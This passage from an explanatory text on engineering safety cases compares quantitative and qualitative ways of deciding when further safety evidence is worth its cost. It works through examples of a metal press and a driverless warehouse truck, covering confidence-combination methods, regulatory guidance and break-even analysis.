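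To combine the two, the assessor adds up the cases in which at least one is sufficient and neither is insufficient:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

The two sources contradict each other in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19 of cases. The rule discards these and divides by the remaining 0.81, which makes the combined evidence about 81% sufficient, 11% insufficient and 7% undecided. The rule assumes the two sources are independent. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are unsettled. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty across a whole safety argument in a similar way, but gives only a simple example.

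Other measures deal with how strongly a piece of evidence should change a belief. Bloomfield and Rushby use them in Assurance 2.0, their stricter method for building safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe several of these "confirmation measures", including one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. Strong evidence for the claim scores close to 1, evidence that is equally likely either way scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0. The truck's pass in the darkened hall scores 0.65, while a pass on a test that every truck passes scores 0.

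Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to an oracle that engineers validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle could have performed well on the old version whether or not it is right for the new one, so the validation scores 0. They reach this conclusion without estimating probabilities. In most cases they advise judging the chances as low, medium or high instead of putting numbers on these measures.

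Some engineers count doubts instead of guessing a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 14|20 means that the developer has found 20 reasons to doubt a claim and resolved 14. The notation does not specify how much each resolved doubt adds to confidence, so the developer cannot use it to calculate the value of resolving a fifteenth.

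### The NASA review

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, looked for every published method of calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found 12 methods in 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages.

They first examined the evidence that each method works. Most papers offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. Two teams had gathered evidence from people. One compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students. The method typically differed from the students by about one step on a verbal scale, roughly as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers, but the team had used the same answers to tune the method. The other team gave a presentation to 21 safety experts. Thirteen of them agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, though they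 had no data on whether it would.

Graydon and Holloway were then able to recalculate the published examples for ten of the methods, and they looked for variations that gave implausible answers. Where they could, they kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing a method. They found variations with implausible answers for nine of the ten methods.

In six methods, good evidence about some things could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. One example had 21 hazards and a calculated confidence of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, which made the proof about one hazard worthless. Confidence fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable under the method. A developer who looked only at the overall figure might never investigate a hazard that nobody had shown to be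 under control.

Another method had the opposite fault of turning small doubts into large ones. Assessors who had high confidence or better that each of 20 hazards was controlled ended up with very low confidence in the system. When Graydon and Holloway tested a third method by lowering confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A fourth method could give very high confidence in a hazard list written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, as long as they worked independently and someone had recorded their training.

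They also objected that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the hazards. In the example with the worthless proof, they merged 19 well-controlled hazards into one and reported that confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which made an acceptable argument unacceptable. However, they mistakenly divided the total for three hazards by 21. The correct result is 0.555, which the method would still accept. The objection holds in a weaker form, because merging hazards changes the result considerably without changing the system.

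A more basic problem is finding reliable inputs. Some industries keep databases of how often components fail, but Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of review supports a given kind of claim. Few of the papers specified how much confidence would be enough to put a system into service.

They concluded that without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, there is "no plausible justification" for using these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They did not conclude that the underlying theories were wrong. They said such evidence could show that different people get similar results from the same argument, that different sound arguments about the same system give similar results, and that systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents over time.

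### How the proponents reply

Bloomfield and Rushby blame most of the implausible results on calculating confidence too early. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate it only after they have looked for doubts and checked that the argument is logically sound. An assessor who found the worthless proof would have it corrected before calculating an average that could hide it.

This works if someone notices the problem, but it does not settle whether a tolerable assurance deficit is worth closing. It is also unclear how doubtful a claim can be and still count as true. Bloomfield and Rushby would reject a claim with a fraction of a per cent of confidence, but they calculate with much weaker claims than an assessor would normally accept. One of their examples, from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), concerns a promise to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a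 week. Confidence is 48% that the developer would detect the problem in time, 81% that it would then update the safety case and 56% that it would then switch the system off. Multiplying these gives 22%.

They have also changed their formulas and no longer recommend the earlier ones for general use. Those usually gave very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument. The assessor now has to choose a formula based on how the supporting claims relate to one another. The table shows the results for three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

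| How the three claims relate | Confidence in the claim they support |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (with 89% and 95% for the later steps) | 76% |
| They cover separate, equally important parts of the problem | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | 90% |
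| They are independent lines of evidence for the whole claim | 99.7% |

The choice of formula can therefore matter far more than whether confidence in the first claim should be 90% or 88%, and assessors have to choose the formula by judgement.

The new formulas can still give odd results. In another example, testing alone gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis alone gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a developer could raise the figure by deleting the analysis from the safety case. Their own formula for completely overlapping evidence implies that confidence should not fall below 95%.

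They call the objection about dividing hazards contrived, saying that arguments tend to divide naturally. Their formula for separate parts of a problem gives a better answer. It weights each part by its share of the risk, so if the 19 merged hazards keep their combined weight, confidence stays at 0.765 however anyone divides the list. The developer then has to estimate each hazard's share of the risk, which a hazard analysis may already have attempted.

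Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids the known counterexamples, but they do not test whether different assessors using it would get similar results, or whether the results would predict accidents.

Engineers rarely use such methods, and Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, point to problems of interpretation, subjectivity and trust as reasons. They propose a language in which assessors describe their belief in words instead of probabilities, on a scale from "reject" to "certain". Only one of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* spoke well of quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities.

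The effort required is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that an argument with about 350 elements would take 14 hours to assess with a Bayesian network, 26 hours with a Dempster-Shafer method and 13 hours with Certus. They based these estimates on timings chosen by intuition, including five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. With about 130 pieces of evidence, those judgements take 11 hours of the total for both Certus and the Bayesian network. If judging a piece of evidence properly took an hour, either method would take more than 130 hours.

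### Which inputs a developer can obtain

A developer can estimate a failure rate if the system faces the same kind of task many times and the tests resemble real use. For the press, it is practical to estimate rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The developer can sometimes also estimate how well a review detects faults by planting some and counting how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 16 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

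If a developer knows how strong each piece of evidence for a claim is, but not how much the pieces overlap, they can only work out a range for the combined confidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, two pieces of evidence that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49%, if they cover the same doubts, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ones. If one piece gives 95% and the other 90%, the range is only 95% to 100%. Conservative Bayesian inference also gives a limit, but only for someone who accepts its starting belief.

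Other inputs rest on judgement, including whether the hazard list is complete, whether the tests resemble real use, and how likely the claim was to be true before anyone tested it. A developer can still calculate with these, but should try every value that a reasonable assessor might defend. Suppose a hidden fault in the press would do £100,000 of harm, and a test would certainly find it. If one assessor puts the chance of such a fault at 1% and another puts it at 20%, the test is worth £1,000 by the first estimate and £20,000 by the second, ignoring the cost of repair. If the test costs £500, the developer should run it whichever assessor is right, but if it costs £5,000, the developer has to decide which one to believe.

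## Weighing cost against confidence without a calculation

Two assessors may agree on which test to run, and why, even if one puts the chance of a hidden fault at 1% and the other at 20%. Menon and colleagues often preferred reasoning in words to formal analysis, but they still want an explicit justification for every gap the developer leaves open.

### What a written justification contains

"Further testing would not be cost-effective" is a conclusion without reasons. A reader cannot tell which tests the developer had in mind, what they would have cost or what harm they might have prevented. A sound justification gives the reader enough detail to disagree with it. It should cover:

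1. what nobody knows, and which claim this weakens
2. what harm could follow if the claim were false, and what else would prevent it
3. which tests, analyses or reviews could supply the missing knowledge
4. how much each of them would add to the evidence already in the file
5. what each would cost in money and delay
6. what the developer could do instead, such as changing the design or restricting the system's use
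7. why it is reasonable to stop.

The fourth item is easy to skip. A developer who writes only that safety is important and testing is expensive has not compared the two. The decision depends on how much the next piece of work would add to the evidence, which can be very little even when the claim is vital.

Leaving a gap open also has costs, which Menon and colleagues say include the need for extra protection elsewhere in the system. If the developer of the metal press skips an analysis of the software, an assessor may refuse to rely on the software alone, and the developer then has to pay for a second switch on every press.

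The length of the justification should depend on the gap in the evidence. One sentence may be enough for an untested indicator lamp, while the software that stops the press may need several pages.

### How much a piece of evidence would add

In 2009 Menon, Hawkins and McDermid of the York group named six factors that affect how much confidence evidence can give. The table applies them to the press.

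| Factor | What to ask | A weakness in the evidence for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much of the claim does the evidence bear on? | The tests used one type of guard switch, but the developer sells presses with two. |
| Coverage | How thoroughly does it examine what lies within its scope? | The testers tried a few thousand of the 1.1 trillion signal combinations. |
| Trustworthiness | Can people rely on the testers, their tools and their procedures? | Nobody had calibrated the timing instrument for three years. |
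| Replicability | Could someone else repeat the work and get the same result? | The testers did not record the software's settings. |
| Independence | Could several pieces of evidence be wrong for the same reason? | One engineer wrote both the code and the tests. |
| Reinforcement | Does more than one piece support the same part of the claim? | Only a single test report covers a power dip while the guard is up. |

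Suppose the press software has passed 300 different tests, and the developer has two weeks left. Running the same tests again would add little, because unchanged software nearly always does the same thing given the same inputs. A second run would confirm that the results are replicable and might expose an intermittent fault, but it would not improve scope, coverage or independence. Ten runs of the 300 tests would also not count as the 2,995 tests that support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because those have to be separate samples of real use.

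Repeating the same tests at another laboratory would give the developer some protection against a careless tester or a faulty instrument, and new tests would improve coverage. A static analysis, which uses a program to examine the code without running it, would probably add more than either, because it can follow paths through the code that no test has taken and isn't affected by mistakes in the test rig. But testing and static analysis may not be fully independent. If the written requirement allows the motor twice the safe stopping time, the software could pass both and still injure someone.

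These descriptions are sometimes enough to rank the options. If the static analysis costs no more than a rerun and is at least as good on every factor, the developer should choose the analysis, no matter how anyone weights the factors. The choice is harder when one option has better coverage and another is more independent, because the factors have no common scale.

Hawkins and Kelly argue that evidence can be sufficient only in relation to a specific claim. A developer therefore cannot rank static analysis above testing for every claim. For example, someone has to test a worn guard switch to find out whether it sticks, because analysis of the code cannot show this.

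### The warehouse truck in words

The developer of the driverless warehouse truck claims that its learned model recognises people in low light. The earlier calculation needed a probability that this claim is false and a monetary value for the resulting injuries. The developer could also argue the case without figures, roughly as follows.

Engineers trained and tested the model almost entirely on pictures of well-lit aisles, so nobody knows how well it works in dim ones. People walk through the dim aisles on every shift. The truck has no other way to detect them, and at full speed it needs early warning to stop. A late detection could kill someone, so this gap in the evidence has a large impact.

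Driving the truck past moving dummies in a darkened hall would test the claim directly, with the real camera and brakes, whereas more pictures from well-lit aisles would not fill the gap. The test would take two weeks and cost much less than slowing the truck down for years. Its main weakness is that a dummy may be easier to recognise than a crouching worker in dark overalls.

The developer could instead impose a speed limit in the dim aisles without testing. That would protect people but slow the work permanently, perhaps unnecessarily. Brighter lamps might cost less than either the test or the limit, but the warehouse would have to agree to them and replace them when they failed. If the warehouse refuses, the developer should run the test and impose the limit if the truck fails. The developer has no good reason to run the truck at full speed with neither the test nor the lamps.

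If the truck passes, the developer has to decide whether to stop testing. Repeating the test with the same dummies would add little. Dressing them in dark overalls and making some of them crouch would take one more day and cover cases nobody has tried, so the developer should do that too. A six-month trial with a supervisor beside every truck would be more realistic, but the developer should not pay for it to make this decision if imposing the speed limit would remove the danger for less money. If the truck reliably detects the crouching dummies, the developer can reasonably stop, provided it investigates any near miss in service.

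This reasoning leads to the same decision as the calculation for a £60,000 test, but only the calculation shows that £150,000 would be too much. Without it, a developer could easily approve either price, because both are well below the £300,000 cost of the speed limit. Reasoning without numbers also makes it easy to treat a pass as proof of safety. In the calculation, the claim still had a 2.3% chance of being false after a pass.

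However, the calculation started from a 10% chance that the claim was false, and nobody had evidence for that figure. A developer who entered 1% instead would have found that the test was worth nothing. In a written argument, the same developer would have to explain why they expected a model that had seen hardly any dim aisles to work in them, and a reviewer could see at once that the explanation was weak.

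Another advantage of the written version is that it includes the lamps, while the calculation compared only full speed and a speed limit. Leaving them out was an oversight rather than a flaw in the method, since anyone who thought of the lamps could have added them. But having to discuss alternatives in a justification gives the developer a chance to think of them.

### Taking and recording the decision

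SSEI's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software* (2009), the York group's guidance for the Ministry of Defence, covers who should decide about a gap and what information they need. In their overview of the standard, Menon and colleagues distinguish between the people who build the software, the people who have to show that it is safe, and the managers, who may work for the main contractor, the ministry or both.

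In ordinary development, managers review the safety argument several times. They can let work continue unchanged only if every gap is justified. If a gap isn't justified yet but someone has identified a way to justify it, work can continue with that task added to the plan. If nobody can see a way to justify a gap, the developers must tell the managers promptly, and the project enters the containment phase.

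The managers then receive two reports along with the safety case. One describes the deficit's known effects on the software and the wider system. The other lists techniques that could address the deficit, explains how they would fit into the safety plan, and compares how they would add assurance. The managers can also look at safety arguments and evidence from similar projects.

Menon and colleagues do not list cost among the contents of either report, although their test requires it. They describe their lists of inputs as a minimum, so a developer can add the price of each technique and the delay it would cause.

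During containment, managers cannot choose to carry on unchanged. The three outcomes open to them would look like this for the truck:

- Proceed with further risk management. The developer adds the test in the darkened hall to its plan or, if it has no time or money for that, asks the warehouse to accept the speed limit.
- Repeat steps with remedial action. If the truck may need a different sensor, the developer stops writing software that depends on the camera until it has reduced the gap.
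- Terminate the process. The developer considers selling the truck only to warehouses that are brightly lit throughout.

In ordinary development, "terminate" means moving the project into containment. Even in containment, it means first looking for a different setting. Menon and colleagues intend managers to consider every reasonable way forward before abandoning a project.

Whatever the outcome, the project must record who took part in the decision and, where appropriate, keep the documents that supported it. If the truck later hits someone in a dim aisle, investigators can find out who accepted the gap and what they knew at the time. A manager who expects to be named may also read the two reports more carefully.

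Managers may take advice from an independent safety adviser, a specialist who can judge whether the evidence is technically sufficient, but they keep the final responsibility. According to the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), an independent assessor should first understand the system and its significance for safety, and then decide how rigorous the assessment needs to be. The assessor then examines the argument, the evidence and the developer's judgements about what is acceptable, such as a decision to leave a gap open.

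This procedure has a weak point in how projects enter containment. The developers decide whether they have justified a gap, and if they persuade themselves that they have, nobody writes the two reports. Managers can still reject the safety argument and send the project into containment, but only if they notice the problem. An independent adviser who reads the justifications as well as the test results is more likely to notice it.

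The 2009 guidance also covers the system only up to its initial acceptance, but a justification can go out of date while it is in service. If the warehouse adds a night shift, many more people may walk through the dim aisles, and somebody has to reopen the decision.

### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* All had worked on real assurance cases, which are like safety cases but may also cover other qualities, such as security. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for cars, including autonomous vehicles, six for defence, and others for railways, aircraft, mines or nuclear plants. Many had experience in several industries. Thirteen were in North America, four in the United Kingdom and two elsewhere in Europe.

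All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Five described a stricter form, in which the reviewer checks separately, at each step of the argument, whether the supporting claims justify the conclusion. Nine used checklists from standards or their own experience, mostly to make sure the case covered every necessary topic. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

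Twelve interviewees had looked for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. One interviewee's company had already produced a safety case for each release of its product when its engineers first looked for defeaters. They found about 25 problems they had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a team can write several safety cases for a product and still overlook serious gaps.

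The interviewees also had reservations about these methods. One thought people trust peer review too much. Others pointed out that a search for doubts has no clear stopping rule. Engineers doing a failure modes and effects analysis, which works through the ways parts of a system can fail, have criteria for deciding when they have finished, but someone looking for reasons to doubt an argument can always look for another. A developer therefore has to judge when to stop looking for gaps as well as when to stop closing them.

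Fourteen interviewees used their assessment results to communicate with others, such as the managers who make decisions, but only six used them to support a decision to put a system into service. Thirteen named extra work as a barrier, and several said it was hard to justify the effort to managers responsible for budgets and schedules. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance, and nine worried that different people would reach different results. Even so, 17 said assessing confidence had helped their projects. Three had also worked on projects where they thought it had done harm.

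The interviewers recruited a small sample through their own professional networks. They asked open questions, so someone who did not mention checklists may still have used them. The findings are a better guide to the range of methods in use than to how common each one is, and they contain little about how people decide that further confidence would cost too much.

### Bias, paperwork and late pressure

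A written justification is open to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, considers this one of their main weaknesses. As Hawkins explains the objection, people writing a safety case presume that the system is safe and then collect material to support this. The temptation grows if they begin after the design is complete, when finding the system unsafe would be expensive.

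Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject the premise that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money. All three work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

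Their point about money also applies to each justification. Testing the press's guard switch in a cold chamber takes a day. If an engineer would need three days to write a convincing explanation of why the test is unnecessary, the developer should run the test.

A safety case can also become an exercise in producing documents. Hawkins cites the loss of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers. He called it "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention, so his review is evidence that careful safety cases can save lives as well as evidence against careless ones.

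Time and money can push a project in the same direction. *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems* (Reinhardt, 2013) examines projects of the Australian Defence Force, which had to ground a fleet of aircraft after a series of flight control problems during test flights. The automatic flight control system had accepted false data from faulty sensors as valid and could change the aircraft's motion abruptly. Pilots were supposed to be able to overpower such errors, but a cockpit change had restricted how far they could move the controls, so in some conditions they might not have had enough control to do it.

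A careful reader might have found several gaps in the safety argument earlier. The argument relied partly on the service history of older systems, which used analogue electronics, whereas the new system used a digital computer. In terms of the 2009 factors, the scope of that evidence did not extend to the new system. Engineers had also done some of the safety work after the design and used it to defend the design instead of improving it. By the time the problems emerged, the project was late and over budget, and there was commercial pressure to resolve them quickly with as little redesign as possible.

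Reinhardt describes a similar pattern in an upgraded flight management system, which helps a crew follow a planned route. Flight tests revealed faults that could have taken the aircraft below its minimum safe altitude. This project was also late and over budget, and there was pressure to fix only those faults without re-examining the rest of the safety argument. But weak analysis and poor reviews had let those faults through, so there was reason to suspect that there were others.

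In both cases the pressure and the gaps occurred together, which does not prove that the pressure caused anyone to accept a gap. Both cases also come from one country's armed forces. But Reinhardt's wider research found that the incentives of the people who decide about risk and evidence are a major factor in whether safety standards work. In some of the Australian projects, the authorities accepted elevated risks when the aircraft entered service.

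The main way to counter confirmation bias is to make people look for evidence against their own conclusions. The 2007 defence standard required contractors to challenge the safety case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it. Under the York group's guidance, managers should not accept a safety argument unless it includes evidence that someone searched for counter-evidence and assessed anything relevant they found. The truck's developer might collect every picture in which the model missed a person and check whether dark pictures are over-represented. It could also ask other companies that use similar cameras about their near misses.

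Hawkins builds this search into the writing of the safety case. After adding each level of claims, the author looks for possible challenges to it and addresses them before adding the next. An independent reviewer then examines the case, possibly several times during development. Because the challenges come early, they can still change the design. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simple infusion pump, so it is not yet clear how well it works on a large project with a fixed delivery date.

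Independent review is limited too, because reviewers usually see only what the project gives them and may share the developers' training and assumptions. In the flight management project, poor review and inspection practices were among the reasons to distrust the software evidence. Developers get more from a reviewer if they ask for something specific, such as the strongest argument for running a test they want to skip.

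Managers still face pressure at the end of a project, even if they have searched for counter-evidence and used an independent reviewer. If the reviewer finds a serious gap a month before delivery, they must choose between an expensive delay and a convenient justification. Reinhardt suggests that the Australian forces might have avoided many of the problems with the flight control system if they had asked for suitable evidence before signing the contract and before the design reviews. Reinhardt also developed a method for writing requirements for evidence into contracts, but could not test it on a real project.

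Developers can also decide in advance how they will act on a test result. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) sets out a procedure for using Certus, the language for stating belief in words. Under this procedure, assessors set the criteria for putting the system into service before they assess the challenges and the evidence. Before the test in the darkened hall, the truck developer could likewise write down how many missed dummies would count as a failure and commit to imposing the speed limit if the truck failed. If the truck then failed a week before delivery, a manager who wanted to ignore the result would have to overrule a written decision.

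## When to calculate and when judgement is enough

Hawkins and Kelly wrote in 2009 that a qualitative comparison of costs and benefits will often "suffice" in place of a formal analysis. A year later, in an overview written with Menon and another colleague, they expected it to be "more beneficial" in many cases. This is a stronger claim because it implies that a calculation could leave the developer worse off, for example by hiding a guess inside a precise figure, and not just that a calculation would be at least as good but not worth the trouble. They did not explain in either publication how to recognise the cases that need a calculation.

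HSE gives more help, although its advice is about measures to reduce risk rather than about safety evidence. For many decisions, it does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis, and a simple comparison may be enough. It expects more rigour where the risk is higher or an accident could kill several people.

HSE also does not let employers rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone to show that a risk is ALARP, or use one to escape a legal duty, defend an intolerable risk or excuse evidently poor engineering. It accepts a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against following good practice only if the employer shows unequivocally that its alternative is at least as effective.

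The same limits make sense for gaps in evidence. If makers of metal presses routinely test their guard switches in the cold, a developer should not be able to skip the test by calculating that cold mornings are rare.

### What people in industry do

The best account of how people weigh safety against cost in practice is *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2017), from a project led by the University of Warwick. It draws on interviews with 21 people from aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and transport.

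The interviewees said they start with a qualitative assessment. They estimate how many people an accident could kill and what a remedy would cost, to the nearest power of ten, relying largely on engineering judgement and "gut feeling". If the cost is not significant, they usually stop there. They turn to quantitative analysis mostly when the risk is close to intolerable, the expense is large and the first assessment was inconclusive. They also use it more for engineering changes than for organisational ones, because they find equipment costs easier to obtain.

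Rail companies behave in much the same way. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, spoke to 22 train operators and a range of other organisations for *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025). Around half of the companies with legal safety duties could give an example of a quantitative cost-benefit analysis. For most decisions, the companies followed a regulation or good practice, and if a measure cost very little they simply took it. Few had a standard ratio of cost to benefit, though Transport for London and ScotRail typically used 3 to 1.

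Both studies were about safety measures such as valves and longer platforms, so they are only indirect evidence of how people decide whether to run another test. Sujan and colleagues also found that people tend to use cost-benefit analysis most for catastrophes, such as explosions and mid-air collisions, whose likelihood they cannot estimate with much confidence. This difficulty applies equally to decisions about tests.

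A team that ranks hazards without a calculation can decide where to start, but it can't tell from the ranking when to stop. Sujan and colleagues describe a hospital team that found 99 hazards in the care of kidney patients having surgery. The team ranked them and worked on the top six, because that was what it had the time, money and authority to do. Nobody could tell the team whether the seventh hazard was acceptable or how much it should spend.

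### Six considerations

From HSE's advice and these habits it is possible to build a rough guide to when a developer should calculate.

| Consideration | Words are usually enough if | A calculation helps more if |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | An established method settles what evidence to gather | The system is new, or the established method fits it badly |
| Stakes | The worst plausible harm is minor | People could die, but the gap is not intolerable |
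| Cost of the evidence | Gathering it costs little more than analysing the choice | It would use up much of the budget or delay the project |
| Probabilities | Nobody can defend even a range | Tests or records give a figure, or at least limits |
| The options | One is at least as good in every respect | Each is better in some respect |
| Who must agree | An assessor wants to check the reasoning | A board has to choose between competing uses of money |

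It makes sense to start with good practice, because it can settle whether more evidence is worth its cost. It helps less with a system like the driverless warehouse truck. There is no established method for showing that a learned model recognises people in dim aisles, and a standard that requires "adequate" testing leaves the developer to decide how much is adequate.

High-stakes decisions need rigour, but they don't always need a calculation. If nobody can estimate how likely an explosion is, having a second expert challenge the safety argument may add more rigour than a calculation would.

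The cost of the evidence is the easiest consideration to apply. The calculation also takes effort, most of it spent finding inputs that a reviewer would accept.

People disagree most about the probabilities. Little and MacLennan (2026), in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1*, a guide for a safety charity, repeat four conditions for a cost-benefit analysis in money. The decision must require comparing costs and benefits, people must be able to quantify and value the outcomes credibly, somebody must have the skill to do the analysis well, and the analysis must be ethically defensible. Many gaps in safety cases, including any doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete, fail the second condition.

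One response is to quantify what can be quantified and describe the rest, but readers tend to notice only the numbers. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, quotes a warning from the US budget office that cost-benefit analysis can mislead when important effects are not expressed in monetary terms. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) argues instead that uncertainty should not excuse an agency from some form of quantification. For a safety case, whether to quantify probably depends on whether anyone can defend a range. If an engineer can defend "between 5% and 30%", leaving it out deprives the reader of useful information.

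When two options are close, only a calculation can separate them, but small errors in the inputs can reverse the answer. If the options remain tied after an honest attempt, choosing the wrong one makes little difference on average, and British law's bias towards safety favours the one that leaves less risk.

The audience should affect how a developer presents a decision more than how they make it. An interviewee from the petrochemical industry told Sujan and colleagues that companies can use cost-benefit analysis to persuade board members to spend money. Regulators tended to question the qualitative risk assessment instead, because its assumptions determine the result of the calculation. Some interviewees feared that people adjust the figures until they get the answer they want, so a figure isn't more reliable because it persuaded a board.

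The considerations in the table can also conflict. For the truck, the high stakes and the options' different strengths favour calculating, but nobody knows how likely the claim about dim light is to be false.

### Break-even analysis

A developer in this position can calculate how high the probability would have to be for the test to be worth buying, rather than estimate the probability itself, and then consider whether it could plausibly be that high. Economists call this break-even analysis. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends it to agencies with serious gaps in their knowledge, but acknowledges that it falls short of a full analysis.

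Little and MacLennan use a break-even calculation to assess a £10,000 grant for designing a safer way for ships' pilots to board at sea. Pilots often climb ladders between moving vessels in bad weather. Nobody could say how many accidents the design would prevent, but at about £13,300 per workplace injury, the grant would pay for itself by preventing 0.75 of an injury. A survey found around 400 incidents in 96,000 UK pilot transfers in 2022, though not all caused injuries. Little and MacLennan therefore think it plausible that the grant will eventually prevent enough harm. This depends on the design being used on ships, which a small grant cannot guarantee.

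For the truck, the unknown is p, the chance that the model cannot recognise people reliably in low light. The other figures are the same as before. If the claim that it can is false, running at full speed carries £2 million of expected harm. A speed limit costs £300,000 and the test costs £60,000. The model has an 80% chance of failing the test if the claim is false and a 5% chance if it is true.

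If the developer does not buy the test, the expected loss is £2,000,000 × p at full speed, or £300,000 with the speed limit. If it does buy the test, it pays £60,000 at once. It pays for the speed limit too if the truck fails, which has a probability of

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

It also bears the £2 million of harm if the claim is false and the truck passes anyway, which has a probability of 0.20p. The expected loss with the test is therefore

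60,000 + 300,000 × (0.05 + 0.75p) + 2,000,000 × 0.20p = 75,000 + 625,000p

The lower limit is the value of p at which buying the test is exactly as good as running at full speed without it:

75,000 + 625,000p = 2,000,000p, so p = 75,000 ÷ 1,375,000, or about 5.5%

The upper limit is where buying the test is exactly as good as imposing the speed limit straight away:

75,000 + 625,000p = 300,000, so p = 225,000 ÷ 625,000 = 36%

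If the chance is below 5.5%, the developer should run the truck at full speed without testing. If it is above 36%, the developer should impose the speed limit without testing, because a pass would be too unlikely to justify the price of the test. Between those two figures, it should buy the test. If one engineer puts the chance at 8% and another at 25%, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because the developer should buy the test either way.

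A reviewer can also use the lower limit to check a justification written entirely in words. A developer who runs the truck at full speed without the test is acting as if the chance of a false claim were below about 1 in 18. The reviewer can ask what supports that belief, even if the developer never wrote down a probability.

The limits move closer together as the test becomes more expensive.

| Price of the test | Worth buying if the chance of a false claim is between |
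|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1.8% and 44% |
| £60,000 | 5.5% and 36% |
| £150,000 | 12% and 22% |
| More than £191,250 | Never |

If the test costs £191,250, the limits on p meet at 15%, where full speed and the speed limit are equally good. A decision-maker can therefore reject a £200,000 version of the test without estimating p.

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests only in between. The speed limit corresponds to the treatment and the false claim to the disease.

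Their method and the truck calculation share a weakness. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the method leads to too little testing when people treat a graded test result as a yes or no. The truck test also gives a graded result, the number of dummies the truck misses, and the developer chooses how many misses count as a failure.

Suppose a stricter pass mark would fail 95% of trucks with a false claim, but also 20% with a true one. The expected loss with the test becomes 120,000 + 325,000p, and the upper limit rises from 36% to about 55%. A developer with serious doubts about the model should consider a stricter pass mark before deciding that the test isn't worth buying.

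Break-even analysis does not help if nobody can narrow the probability. If reasonable assessors could defend both 1%, which favours full speed, and 60%, which favours an immediate speed limit, the break-even points do not show which figure to believe. The developer then has to argue in words or look for an option that works at either probability, such as better lamps.

### Inputs that may be wrong by a factor of three

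The limits of 5.5% and 36% depend on other estimates, including the £2 million of harm, and HSE warns that such inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. HSE usually requires a sensitivity analysis from an employer who wants to reject a measure as too expensive. For the truck, changing only the harm estimate gives these results.

| Harm if the claim is false | Value of the test if p is 10% | A £60,000 test is worth buying if p is between |
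|---|---|---|
| £667,000 | £15,833 | 24% and 63% |
| £2 million | £122,500 | 5.5% and 36% |
| £6 million | £142,500 | 1.6% and 16% |

On the original figures the test is worth about twice its price, but if the harm is a third of the estimate, the test's value falls by almost nine-tenths and the developer should not buy it. If the harm is three times the estimate, the value hardly rises, as in the earlier calculation where harm counted three times.

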